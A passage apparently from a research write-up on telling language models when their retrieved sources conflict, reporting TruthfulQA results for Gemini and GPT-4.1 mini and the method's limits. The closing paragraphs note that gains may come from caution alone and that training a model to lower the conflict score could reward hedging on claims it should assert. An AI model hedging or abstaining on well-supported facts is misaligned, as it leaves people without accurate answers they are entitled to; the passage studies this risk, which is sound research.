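Showing the models the conflicts raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points over web pages alone, but by only about 1 to 2 points over the control prompt. On the questions where the method found a conflict, both models were much more likely to correct a wrong answer than to spoil a right one. Gemini corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and spoiled 5 of its 171 right ones, while GPT-4.1 mini corrected 16 of 43 and spoiled 8 of 207.

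Some of the improvement may come from the way TruthfulQA phrases its answers. For a question about the biggest university "in the country", the correct option is that it depends on the country. A model that has just been shown that its sources disagree may be more likely to choose that option, so it might score higher through caution alone. Because every question in the benchmark has a correct answer, the experiment also does not show whether seeing a conflict would make a model abstain when neither account is better supported.

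The method gives every document equal weight, regardless of how reliable it is or whether it copied another. In one case, a model had correctly answered that chewing gum is not illegal in Singapore, although importing and selling it are. After seeing the conflicts, it switched to "illegal" because that claim appeared on several authoritative-looking pages. If twelve good reference works support a claim and one conspiracy website contradicts it, the simpler score counts the claim as conflicted, just as it would if the sources were evenly split. The ratio reflects the imbalance, at 1/13, but a developer who trained a model to lower either score would still reward it for hedging on a claim that it should assert.
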